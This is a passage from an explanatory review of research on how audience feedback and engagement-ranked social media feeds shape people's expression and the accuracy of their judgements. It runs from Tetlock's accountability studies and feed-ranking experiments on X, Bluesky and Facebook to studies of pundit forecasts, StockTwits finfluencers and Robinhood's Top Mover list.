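| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

When people expected an audience but had not yet stated a position, their thinking was most complex if they did not know the audience's views. If they knew those views, they shifted their own towards them. Once people had stated a position, expecting an audience made their thinking simpler, because they spent the time collecting reasons they were right.

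Participants seem to have partly adopted the other person's view as they thought about the issue, rather than only claiming to agree. Their conformity disappeared when they had to state a position before writing down their thoughts, and it shrank when the researchers accounted for what they had written.

Complex thinking is not necessarily accurate, and views on capital punishment can't be checked against a correct answer. Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier experiments with firmer measures, including one in which people who expected to justify their predictions about other people's behaviour were less overconfident.

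*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when having to justify oneself reduces bias, makes no difference or makes bias worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. For accountability to help, people must learn before making a judgement that they will have to answer for it. They must also respect the audience without knowing its views, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, a commentary on a book by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, adds that they must believe the audience is well informed and wants accuracy.

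Being watched is therefore not harmful in itself. But the public-health adviser's situation meets almost none of these conditions. She knows which statements make the producer call, and she has last month's warnings to defend. Her job may also be insecure. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which people put the most resources into a failing policy when their jobs were at risk and they answered to a sceptical board.

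There is some evidence that professionals behave this way too. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead them to stress information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Organisations can influence this because they often decide who answers to whom. The National Academies note that an intelligence agency could make analysts answer to colleagues whose views they do or don't know, and could judge them on their reasoning or on whether they turned out to be right.

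### Learning what earns likes

On social media, likes and shares usually soon reveal an audience's views. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied how this feedback affects moral outrage on Twitter. They counted a tweet as outraged if its author responded to a perceived wrong with emotions such as anger or disgust, and blamed someone or wanted them punished. They trained a classifier on 26,000 tweets and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's disputed confirmation to the US Supreme Court in 2018. The others, less political on average, had tweeted about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from a plane.

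When likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day of tweeting. For someone who posts ten outraged tweets a day, that is about a quarter of a tweet more. Brady and colleagues argue that these small effects can add up over time and across a network. Longtime Twitter users reacted less to recent feedback, possibly because they had already adapted.

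The researchers adjusted for how much people tweeted, how many followers they had and what feedback their other tweets received, and they checked that events affecting everyone on a given day did not explain the result. But a story that held the attention of one user's followers for two days could still have raised the likes that user received on the first day and the outrage they expressed on the second.

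Two experiments with 120 people each avoid this problem, because the researchers controlled the likes. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from a supposed new network. They then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average. People who had seen only neutral tweets while scrolling chose the outraged tweet about 37% of the time at first, and the odds that they would choose it rose by about 10% with each choice. People who had seen mostly outraged tweets started at about 83%, before they had received any likes.

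In the second experiment, outrage still earned more likes in the outraged network, but neutral tweets earned more in the neutral one. Participants in the neutral network learned to post neutral tweets at least as readily as those in the outraged network learned to post outraged ones. Likes therefore lead people to post whatever the audience rewards, which need not be outrage. Because participants were told to maximise likes, the experiments show that people can learn what an audience wants and supply it, but not how many would choose to.

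None of these studies scored whether the tweets were true or the outrage deserved, so they are evidence about expression more than judgement. A follow-up by Brady, Luo and colleagues, *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, comes closer to measuring judgement. They asked Twitter users how outraged they felt about what they had posted, and asked other people to estimate this from the messages. The observers consistently overestimated the users' outrage. If likes encourage people to express more outrage, readers may form an even more exaggerated idea of how angry others are.

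### Five ways to choose posts

An audience's votes also help to decide what everyone else reads. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, tested what this does to beliefs, and published a second version of *Simple changes* in 2026 with the same main conclusions. First, about 500 Americans voted up, voted down or passed on 72 short posts about six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts:

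- whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record (it was)
- whether President Biden's approval rating would be above 44% at the end of that month (it was not)
- whether the S&P 500, an index of American shares, would close lower that day than six months earlier (it did not)

About 1,000 other people then rated their opinion on each topic from 0 to 100, read three posts about it and rated their opinion again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five feeds.

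The random feed picked three posts at random. The engagement feed picked those with the most votes, up or down. The personalised engagement feed picked those with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side.

*Bridging-based ranking* favours content that appeals to people on opposing sides. This feed picked the posts with the most even split between liberal and conservative upvotes, so a post with 10 of each would beat one with 120 and 80. X uses a bridging method to choose among the notes that users write to correct misleading posts. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an early version of that system, found that the bridging method was better than a non-bridging one at picking notes that people of different politics considered helpful.

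People can agree on a wrong forecast, so *intelligence-based ranking* instead favours content likely to change people's beliefs in ways that make their combined judgement more accurate. An algorithm cannot check a forecast in advance, so the researchers used a stand-in. They showed liberals the posts with the most conservative upvotes and liberal passes combined, and showed conservatives those with the most liberal upvotes and conservative passes. They hoped this would expose people to "inconvenient facts" their own side had neglected.

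To compare the feeds, Burton and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 100 people from each feed's readers. They calculated how often a group from one feed improved more than a group from another, averaged over the relevant topics. A result of 50% means no difference. The table shows how often the intelligence-based feed did better on the three forecasts.

| Compared with | Accuracy of the group's average forecast | Average accuracy of individuals |
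|---|---|---|
| Random | 67% | 80% |
| Personalised engagement | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | 57% | 59% |
| Engagement, not personalised | 17% | 25% |

On the opinion topics, bridging produced more consensus than personalised engagement in 65% of comparisons. It produced more consensus than the other three feeds in only 33% to 38% of comparisons, so it did worse than picking posts at random.

The personalised engagement feed did worst overall on both accuracy and consensus, but its readers found the posts more insightful than readers of any other feed did, and gave them more upvotes and fewer downvotes. Readers rated the plain engagement feed's posts the least civil and the most emotional, but that feed did better on accuracy than the feed designed for accuracy. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* quotes Burton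 as saying that intelligence-based ranking beat "engagement-based ranking" on accuracy. In the 2024 results, it beat only the personalised version of the two engagement feeds.

The two engagement feeds also differed in what they rewarded, though their names don't show it. The personalised feed counted only upvotes, so it rewarded approval, while the other also counted downvotes. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of approval from the effect of personalisation. Personalisation seems the more likely cause, since people upvoted 57% of the posts that fitted their views and only 24% of those that did not, and three posts that a reader's own side likes will mostly repeat what that side already believes.

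The percentages in the table are weaker evidence than they look. Burton and colleagues did not test them for significance, because drawing more groups would have made any difference appear significant. Each feed had only about 200 readers, and the averages of groups of 100 drawn from them vary about as much as the average of all 200 would vary by chance if the experiment were repeated. By a rough calculation, a feed would have to win about 97% of comparisons on a single topic, or nearly 90% on each of three, to meet the usual standard of significance. None of the averages is that high, but results varied a great deal between topics, so the averages may hide a strong effect on one topic. Ordinary tests support the finding that readers liked the personalised feed best, so it is firmer than the finding that the feed misled them.

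Three forecasts are also too few to distinguish good judgement from luck. Readers whose feed happened to feature alarming posts about heat would have seemed to have good judgement in July 2023, regardless of how good the arguments in those posts were.

If feeds change beliefs, they probably do so more through which posts they show than through the order of the posts. Chan and Saha (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people the same posts in different orders in a simulated Reddit feed. Posts lower down received about 40% less engagement, but their position did not affect how people judged their trustworthiness or quality. Leaving material out may also make people misjudge how much they know. PsyPost's *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* describes an experiment in which an algorithm hid much of the material in an artificial learning task. Participants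 assumed that what they saw was representative and thought they had learned more than they had.

### From headlines to high stakes

Because researchers assigned the rewards and feeds at random, these experiments can show that a reward or a feed caused a change. They are much weaker evidence of how large the change would be elsewhere. Rathje and colleagues paid 50 cents for 13 correct answers and a dollar for 15, but people offered money for accuracy averaged about 11, so most of them probably earned nothing. The bonus for pleasing an audience was just as small, so people who could earn both had equal financial incentives to be accurate and to please. The adviser's rewards strongly favour attention, and none of these experiments tested how judgement responds to such an imbalance.

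Higher stakes do not necessarily make people judge better. Tetlock and colleagues cite a laboratory finding that people became more overconfident when a judgement task was made more important, but less overconfident when they had to justify their answers.

The exposure was also short. Burton and colleagues' participants read three posts per topic and answered straight away, so the effect may have faded by the next morning, or it might have grown with years of daily reading. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form*, the team deliberately tested highly simplified algorithms as a first step. Experiments on live platforms can follow people for weeks.

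Laboratory experiments also leave out selection, because they keep the same participants regardless of what they say. A television producer can replace cautious experts with alarmists, so the views on air can change even if no expert changes their mind.

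## Field studies of engagement-ranked feeds

Unlike the laboratory experiments, studies on live platforms use people's own feeds, with their usual mix of friends, newspapers and strangers. An *audit* compares what two rankings would show the same user at the same moment, so it mainly measures exposure. A *field experiment* gives people different rankings for weeks and then asks what they feel or believe. Most of these studies compare engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, usually only from accounts the user follows. Chronological order is also biased, because accounts that post often fill more of the feed, but it does not use predictions of how people will react.

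### Angrier tweets that readers did not want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter over about two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based timeline would have shown to each of 806 American users. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and reported how angry the author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

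The table shows how far the engagement timeline differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.75 standard deviations would mean that a random political tweet from the engagement timeline was angrier than one from the chronological timeline about 70% of the time. The engagement timeline's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. They left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08), but also a little happier.

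Earlier research had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but perhaps because people chose to follow emotional accounts. The chronological timeline already reflects whom people follow, so that choice cannot explain the extra anger in the engagement timeline. People also don't seem to want this anger. Twitter's internal tests had shown that the engagement timeline keeps people on the platform longer, yet they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline, as the two-selves model would predict. An economist might reply that people tell researchers they dislike angry politics because it sounds better than admitting they enjoy it.

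Milli and colleagues also tried a different ranking on the same data. Each participant had rated about 20 tweets, and the researchers kept the ten that the participant most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement timeline. But almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the participant's political opponents and tweets attacking the participant's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, they greatly reduced hostility without showing participants more tweets from their own side.

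A platform might not do as well, because the researchers sorted tweets by answers they already had, while a platform would have to predict those answers from a small number of surveys. But it would have far more than 20 tweets to choose from, perhaps including more civil ones by the reader's opponents.

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed these data for a sample of 188 left-leaning and 188 right-leaning participants to see which accounts benefited from the ranking. In chronological order, six of the ten accounts that reached the most participants were news organisations, including the Associated Press and Fox News. All six dropped out of the top ten under engagement ranking. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, reached 94 participants in chronological order and 179 under engagement ranking.

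Right-leaning accounts gained visibility overall. The gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or retweeted the account, and whether it was verified. These are only correlations, but they suggest the ranking rewarded agitation rather than a particular political side.

### Replies and stated values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) audited the For You feed on X, formerly Twitter, in September and October 2024 for *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. Using posts from the accounts each person followed, they then estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the feed.

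The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with the values in posts from accounts they followed and with the values that X amplified. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The correlation averaged 0.30 for posts from followed accounts and was −0.15 for the values that X amplified. Posts about tradition, security and following rules gained visibility, while posts about caring for others lost it.

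The mismatch was larger for Democrats (a correlation of −0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), as it was in a second study (−0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans). The estimates of what X amplified appear to cover all users together. If so, they show that X favoured values many people rank low, but not that it picked the wrong posts for individual users, and the gap between the parties may only reflect their different values.

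Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values (correlations of 0.22 to 0.41), but their replies were almost uncorrelated with their values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). X gives replies a high weight, so if people reply to posts that annoy them, the feed will show them more annoying posts, which will get more replies. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* overstates the finding by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The data don't show this for likes and reposts, which made up most of the engagement.

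The evidence on replies is also thin. It comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagement was replies, which would be about 65. Epstein and colleagues say that their explanation still needs a causal test. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) offers some support, quoting Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying that the reply predictor was the largest cause of "ragebait" in the feed. According to Bier, X raised the weight on replies to friends' posts 15-fold in July 2026, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. He gave no data, but if this is right, the 2024 results no longer describe the feed.

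Participants also overestimated how well the feed matched their values. People who don't notice a mismatch are less likely to change their settings or leave, so usage figures may not reveal the problem.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Experiments can show what weeks of reading a feed do to people, which an audit cannot. The psychologist William Brady, who had earlier studied how likes affect outrage on Twitter, ran one with colleagues on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the study, which appeared in Nature in 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election and surveyed them every week. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was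 chronological, and the third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the prominence of extreme users who post often.

The engagement feed contained more outrage and politics than the chronological feed. Northwestern reports an increase of about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from the university's business school, gives an increase of 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80% may apply only to outrage.

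Besides exposure, the study measured the accuracy of people's beliefs. People with the engagement feed overestimated how much their network disliked the other party. They were also less accurate about how acceptable others found toxic posts, though the two university accounts differ on the direction of this error. Brady told Northwestern that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", which would mean they thought others were more tolerant than they really were. According to Kellogg Insight, they thought others were less tolerant than they really were. The Kellogg version is more likely to be right, because both accounts present the result as a surprise, and Brady attributes it to the fights that toxic posts provoke, which make the network appear to disapprove of such posts.

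The engagement feed did not significantly change what people posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic or outraged posts, and small groups produced most of the extreme content and most of the reactions to it. The model by Germano and colleagues predicts that rewarding likes will mislead people under conditions close to these.

The diversified feed showed people less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed and gave them a more accurate idea of how acceptable toxic posts were. After the election, they also enjoyed Bluesky more. It is unclear how much of the reduction in toxicity was built into the feed. Kellogg Insight reports that the algorithm made certain accounts less prominent without assessing content, whereas Northwestern University lists a lower probability of toxic posts among the feed's design features.

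The researchers built the engagement feed to imitate commercial ones, and Bluesky's users lean to the left, so these effects may differ in size on X or Facebook. More generally, people can misjudge the public when they see it through an engagement-ranked feed. If the public-health adviser reads such a feed to find out how Democrats and Republicans will receive a joint appeal, she may expect more hostility between them than there is and decide against making the appeal.

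### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on political opinions. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 participants in the final survey, about three-quarters had used the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest had chosen the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

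| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Algorithmic, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities typical of Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

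Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also made opinions more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. This shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions.

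Neither change affected which party people identified with, or their *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Affective polarisation can change within weeks, however. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), by Piccardi and colleagues, changed it by moving hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in people's feeds on X. This had no significant effect on the usual engagement measures. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, describes further alternatives from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a trial of new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit.

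Gauthier and colleagues attribute the different effects of switching X's algorithm on and off to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow those activists. Anyone who later turned the algorithm off would still see their posts in the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm on led people to follow more conservative activists, by 0.18 standard deviations, while switching it off did not significantly change whom they followed.

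The table fits this explanation, because everyone who had ever used the algorithm gave similar answers, whether they had just started, just stopped or used it throughout. The test of switching the algorithm off involved more than 3,700 people, enough to rule out a reversal anywhere near 0.12 standard deviations, so a lack of data doesn't explain the apparent lack of effect.

However, the researchers inferred that the effect lasts without observing it directly, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The closest they came to testing this was to examine the chronological feeds of people who had just spent seven weeks with the algorithm. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these feeds than in the feeds of people who had stayed on chronological order. But only 599 participants supplied feed data at the end, and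 about a quarter of all participants had started on the chronological feed, so this comparison probably rests on about 150 people.

The two groups also differed from the start. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated, and more of them used X for hard news. The results hold when the researchers adjust for such differences, but as they acknowledge, people who want control over their feeds may also react differently to losing it. A better test would be to switch chronological users to the algorithmic feed for some weeks, then switch half of them back and see whether their opinions return to where they began.

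### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, ran an experiment with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 American election. They gave consenting users a chronological feed instead of the default algorithmic one. Guess and colleagues report that, on both platforms, these users spent much less time and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes, polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly over three months.

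If Gauthier and colleagues are right, this experiment could not have detected the algorithm's main effect, because it only switched the algorithm off, and participants may still have been following accounts the algorithm had recommended years earlier. Studies in which people leave a platform altogether give this view some support. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarised, and deactivation removes both the algorithm and the accounts people follow.

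Another experiment from the same collaboration counts against this explanation, at least for Facebook. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues reduced what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. They found no measurable effect on any of eight outcomes, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims, though some change would be expected if such sources had been holding people's attitudes in place. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, reducing reshared posts did not change attitudes either. A third may have been too small a reduction. People may also keep opinions long after they stop hearing the arguments for them, but in that case the accounts they follow matter less than Gauthier and colleagues suggest.

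The results from X and Meta also conflict less than they first appear to. Switching X's algorithm on had no effect on affective polarisation or partisanship, so the absence of such effects on Meta's platforms needs no special explanation. The results differed only on questions about policy and current events. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts on balance, whereas an algorithm that promoted both sides equally might move some people left and others right, leaving the average unchanged. Many of the accounts in a Facebook feed also belong to friends and relatives, whom people would probably follow whatever the algorithm recommended. Nobody has yet tested switching Facebook's algorithm on for people who have never used it, and such people would now be hard to find.

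### Changed opinions and worse ones

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues did not score any answer against the facts, so it cannot show whether people with the algorithm judged better or worse. Most of the questions were about values, or mixed facts with values. A person who starts to rank inflation above health care has changed their priorities, but has not made a mistake. Whether the investigations into Trump were acceptable depends partly on what he had done and partly on how one thinks prosecutors should treat a presidential candidate. If the algorithm had made people's views more liberal by the same amount, that would not have been evidence of better judgement either.

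The random assignment shows that people's opinions depended on something unrelated to the merits of the case. About 7 in 100 people took a less favourable view of Ukraine's president because of which feed they happened to get. That is a reason to be less confident in opinions formed this way. But people who happen to read different newspapers will also form different opinions, and some may be better informed as a result. To find out whether a feed left people better or worse informed, researchers would have to ask questions with right answers, as Burton and colleagues did with their three forecasts in the laboratory.

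Few field studies have tested how engagement ranking affects the accuracy of people's beliefs or the quality of their decisions. Milli and colleagues measured exposure, feelings and preferences. Epstein and colleagues measured exposure, and the only belief they checked was how well people thought the feed matched their values. The Bluesky experiment found that engagement ranking made people's beliefs about others' attitudes less accurate. The chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant difference in political knowledge between the rankings, but political knowledge is a different measure from how well people judge what will happen or what to do about it.

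The measured effect of a feed also depends on what it is compared with. Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024), in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, asked people to leave Facebook during the 2022 French presidential election. Those who left felt better but knew less about politics. An engagement-ranked feed may therefore leave people better informed than no feed, but less well informed than another ranking would. Chronological order is not necessarily a better ranking, since it increased people's exposure to untrustworthy sources on Meta's platforms.

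None of these studies took place in an emergency, but the data from X give some idea of how a warning might spread in one. Gauthier and colleagues found that news organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feeds they collected and 11.3% in the algorithmic ones, while official accounts supplied about 5% of both. The adviser's forecast of a hospital bed shortage would probably have been about as visible in either feed if a ministry had posted it. If newspapers had posted it, the algorithm would have cut its share of the feed by more than half, unless they had made it alarming enough to attract replies.

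## Track records of forecasters, investors and executives

Forecasts, share tips and scientific findings eventually turn out right or wrong, unlike most of the opinions measured in the feed experiments. Researchers can therefore score them and compare the scores with the attention each received.

Most of these comparisons lack random assignment, so a link between attention and poor judgement could have more than one cause. Audiences and editors may favour people whose judgement was already worse (*selection*), or attention may make people's judgement worse (*adaptation*). A television producer could correct for selection by inviting different experts, but under adaptation the new experts' judgement would get worse too.

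### Political experts and the limelight

The best-known evidence comes from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who also studied accountability. He spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), a later paper, counts about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts.

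A typical question offered three outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. As Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, the experts divided ten points among the outcomes by how likely they thought each was. Tetlock scored them on calibration and on *discrimination*, which rewards high probabilities for what happens and low ones for what doesn't. Someone who always gives each outcome a one-third probability is perfectly calibrated but scores zero on discrimination. On average, the experts barely beat that strategy. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock says that when the experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time.

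Good forecasters differed from bad ones in their style of thinking, and hardly at all in experience or qualifications. Tetlock calls people who apply one big idea everywhere *hedgehogs*, and people who combine many ideas and qualify their claims *foxes*. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the hedgehogs did clearly worse than random guessing and the foxes somewhat better.

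Experts who tended to weigh both sides of an argument were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less famous (0.28). In *How Accurate Are Your Pet Pundits?* (2010), an essay for Project Syndicate, Tetlock reports that hedgehogs make more mistakes but get more Google hits, his measure of fame.

These correlations are modest. If balance and prominence both followed bell curves, about 59% of the less balanced half of the experts would be in the more prominent half, compared with 41% of the more balanced half. Neither figure directly links prominence to accuracy. If style of thinking were the only connection between prominence and overconfidence, their correlation would be about 0.37 × 0.28 = 0.10, which is weak, but the true figure may be higher. *Everybody's an Expert*, Louis Menand's New Yorker review, quotes a passage in which Tetlock writes that "experts in demand" were more overconfident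 than their obscure colleagues, but the passage does not say by how much.

The boldest forecasters made large errors. In Tetlock's essay, the pessimists he calls "doomsters" gave bleak ten-year scenarios a 70% probability, but 12% came true. If every forecast had been 70%, the Brier score would be 0.12 × 0.3² + 0.88 × 0.7² = 0.44, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The optimists ("boomsters") gave rosy scenarios a 65% probability, and 15% came true. Hedgehogs still make more of the spectacular correct predictions, as Tetlock explains in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*.

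Tetlock stresses selection as the explanation. He imagines a producer choosing between an expert who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia and one who expects more of the same, and thinks the producer would obviously choose the first. This is a thought experiment, not data about producers. In the book he writes that causality "surely flows in both directions", but he describes only how overconfidence could lead to attention, not how attention could make experts overconfident. Overconfident experts may be more quotable, and they may also seek more attention.

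To find out whether experts adapt to fame, a researcher would have to follow the same people before and after they became famous. Tetlock's study still provides some evidence, because its experts took part anonymously. Someone who exaggerates only in public had no reason to do so in his questionnaire, so the prominent experts' overconfidence must have been sincere, or at least habitual. Their public statements may have been even more overconfident.

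Famous experts may also do worse because they get harder questions. That could explain their mistakes on television, but Tetlock set the questions in his study. Prominent experts might still specialise in unstable countries, where anyone would be wrong more often. Difficulty alone does not explain overconfidence, though, because a well-calibrated expert would give less extreme probabilities on hard questions. Tetlock also asked experts about matters outside their own fields, and the cleanest test would compare famous and obscure experts on identical questions.

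Tetlock asked experts about wars and economic crises, but they risked nothing by answering and worked alone, without the colleagues and statistical models that a ministry would use. Forecasting is also only part of an adviser's job. Tetlock considers experts very good at asking the right questions and sketching options, which his scores do not measure.

### Share tips and their followers

Forecasts about share prices can be checked much sooner than forecasts about wars. *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) analysed 72 million posts by about 29,000 users of StockTwits, a social network for discussing shares. For each day that a user was positive or negative about a company, the study calculated the share's return over the next 20 trading days, minus the return expected from similar shares. A fall after a negative post counted as a success. A user's measured *alpha* is the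 average of these results.

Luck strongly affects such averages. The median alpha was −0.37% a month, while the median standard error was 2.86%. Kakhbod and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which a user's true alpha is positive, zero or negative, and luck adds normally distributed noise. They estimate that 28% of users are skilled, 17% are unskilled and 55% are "antiskilled", meaning their tips do worse than chance. An investor who followed the antiskilled users would have earned 2.3% a month less than the expected return.

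Swiss Finance Institute's *Finfluencers under the Microscope* found that users with more followers were less likely to be skilled and more likely to be antiskilled, as were users who posted more often or more optimistically. Antiskilled users tended to praise shares that had just risen, and the less skilled were most active around price peaks. The paper concludes that frequent, entertaining engagement mattered most for popularity.

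Most of these "influencers" had few followers, however. The average was 1,037, but the median was 10, and nine in ten had fewer than 135. The pattern may therefore be better evidence about ordinary users than about those with large followings.

The estimates of skill also depend on how precisely the study measured each user's alpha. One user's alpha is 8,637 standard errors below zero. That standard error is implausibly small, presumably because a few posts happened to precede almost identical returns. The model treats such standard errors as accurate, which could make it classify too many users as skilled or antiskilled.

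Measurement may also explain part of the link with activity. Someone with 20 posts and mediocre results could still be skilled, because 20 posts are too few to tell, but someone with 5,000 posts and the same results almost certainly isn't. The researchers estimate that a tenfold increase in posts lowers the probability of being skilled by 3.3 percentage points, while raising the probability of being unskilled by 2.5 points and of being antiskilled by only 0.9 points. The same problem could affect the result about followers if users who post more also have more followers.

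The study describes whom people follow, which fits selection, but it does not track users as their audiences grow. Kakhbod and colleagues report that skill is persistent, which would count against adaptation. But they checked this by comparing first-year estimates with estimates from the whole period, which includes the first year.

Other studies they cite have mixed results. Dim (2022) found that 56% of authors on Seeking Alpha, a site that vets its contributors, predicted returns correctly, which suggests that editors can help. But Goutte (2020) found that StockTwits users did better than Seeking Alpha's. Cookson and Niessner (2020) found that optimism among professionals on StockTwits predicted positive returns.

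### Shares on a list

An app can steer people's purchases even without an influencer. Robinhood, an American brokerage, offers commission-free trading on a simple mobile app. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses records of how many Robinhood users held each share between May 2018 and August 2020.

Robinhood's "Top Mover" list showed the 20 shares whose prices had changed most that day in either direction. Most other services list gainers and losers separately. Private investors in general bought gainers much more heavily than losers, but Robinhood users bought losers at least as eagerly as gainers.

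That difference could simply reflect the kind of people who use Robinhood, but the list also left out companies worth less than $300 million. Barber and colleagues compared companies just above that limit with companies just below it whose prices had moved by similar amounts. Purchases by Robinhood users jumped at the limit, but not at an invented limit of $250 million. A company worth $310 million is otherwise much like one worth $290 million, so the list itself probably caused the extra purchases.

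Robinhood users were also especially drawn to stocks in the news. When the app failed for almost a whole trading day in March 2020, private investors' share of all trading fell to 6% below its usual level across the market and 28% below it in the 50 stocks most likely to attract attention.

Shares that Robinhood users rushed to buy tended to do badly afterward. Each day, the researchers picked out the shares whose number of Robinhood holders had grown fastest, which gave them 4,884 cases. These shares rose by 14% on average that day, then lost 4.7% relative to the market over the next 20 trading days. Losses were larger after larger rushes, averaging 1.8% when the number of holders grew by at least 10% in a day and 19.6% in the 45 cases where it grew by at least 750%. The losses occurred only in companies worth less than $1 billion, where a crowd of small investors can more easily push up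 the price.

The comparison at $300 million shows that the list changed what people bought, but it doesn't show that the list caused these losses. People also find shares through news and forums such as Reddit's WallStreetBets, so many of the rushes might have happened without the list.

Welch (2020) found that Robinhood users as a whole did not underperform the usual benchmarks, and Barber and colleagues found the same. This is compatible with losses on purchases made during rushes, because those purchases were a small share of users' holdings. About nine rushes a day with 1,100 new holders each add up to some 200,000 purchases a month, while users held almost 15 million positions on an average day. If all positions were the same size, a 4.7% loss on those purchases would cost users as a group less than 0.1% a month. That is too little to notice in the total, although the 4.7% loss matters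 to the people who joined the rushes.

This concerns the audience's own decisions, so it isn't evidence of selection or adaptation among experts. Robinhood earns money when its users trade, whether or not the trades are wise, much as a broadcaster earns money when people watch.

### Copying the winners

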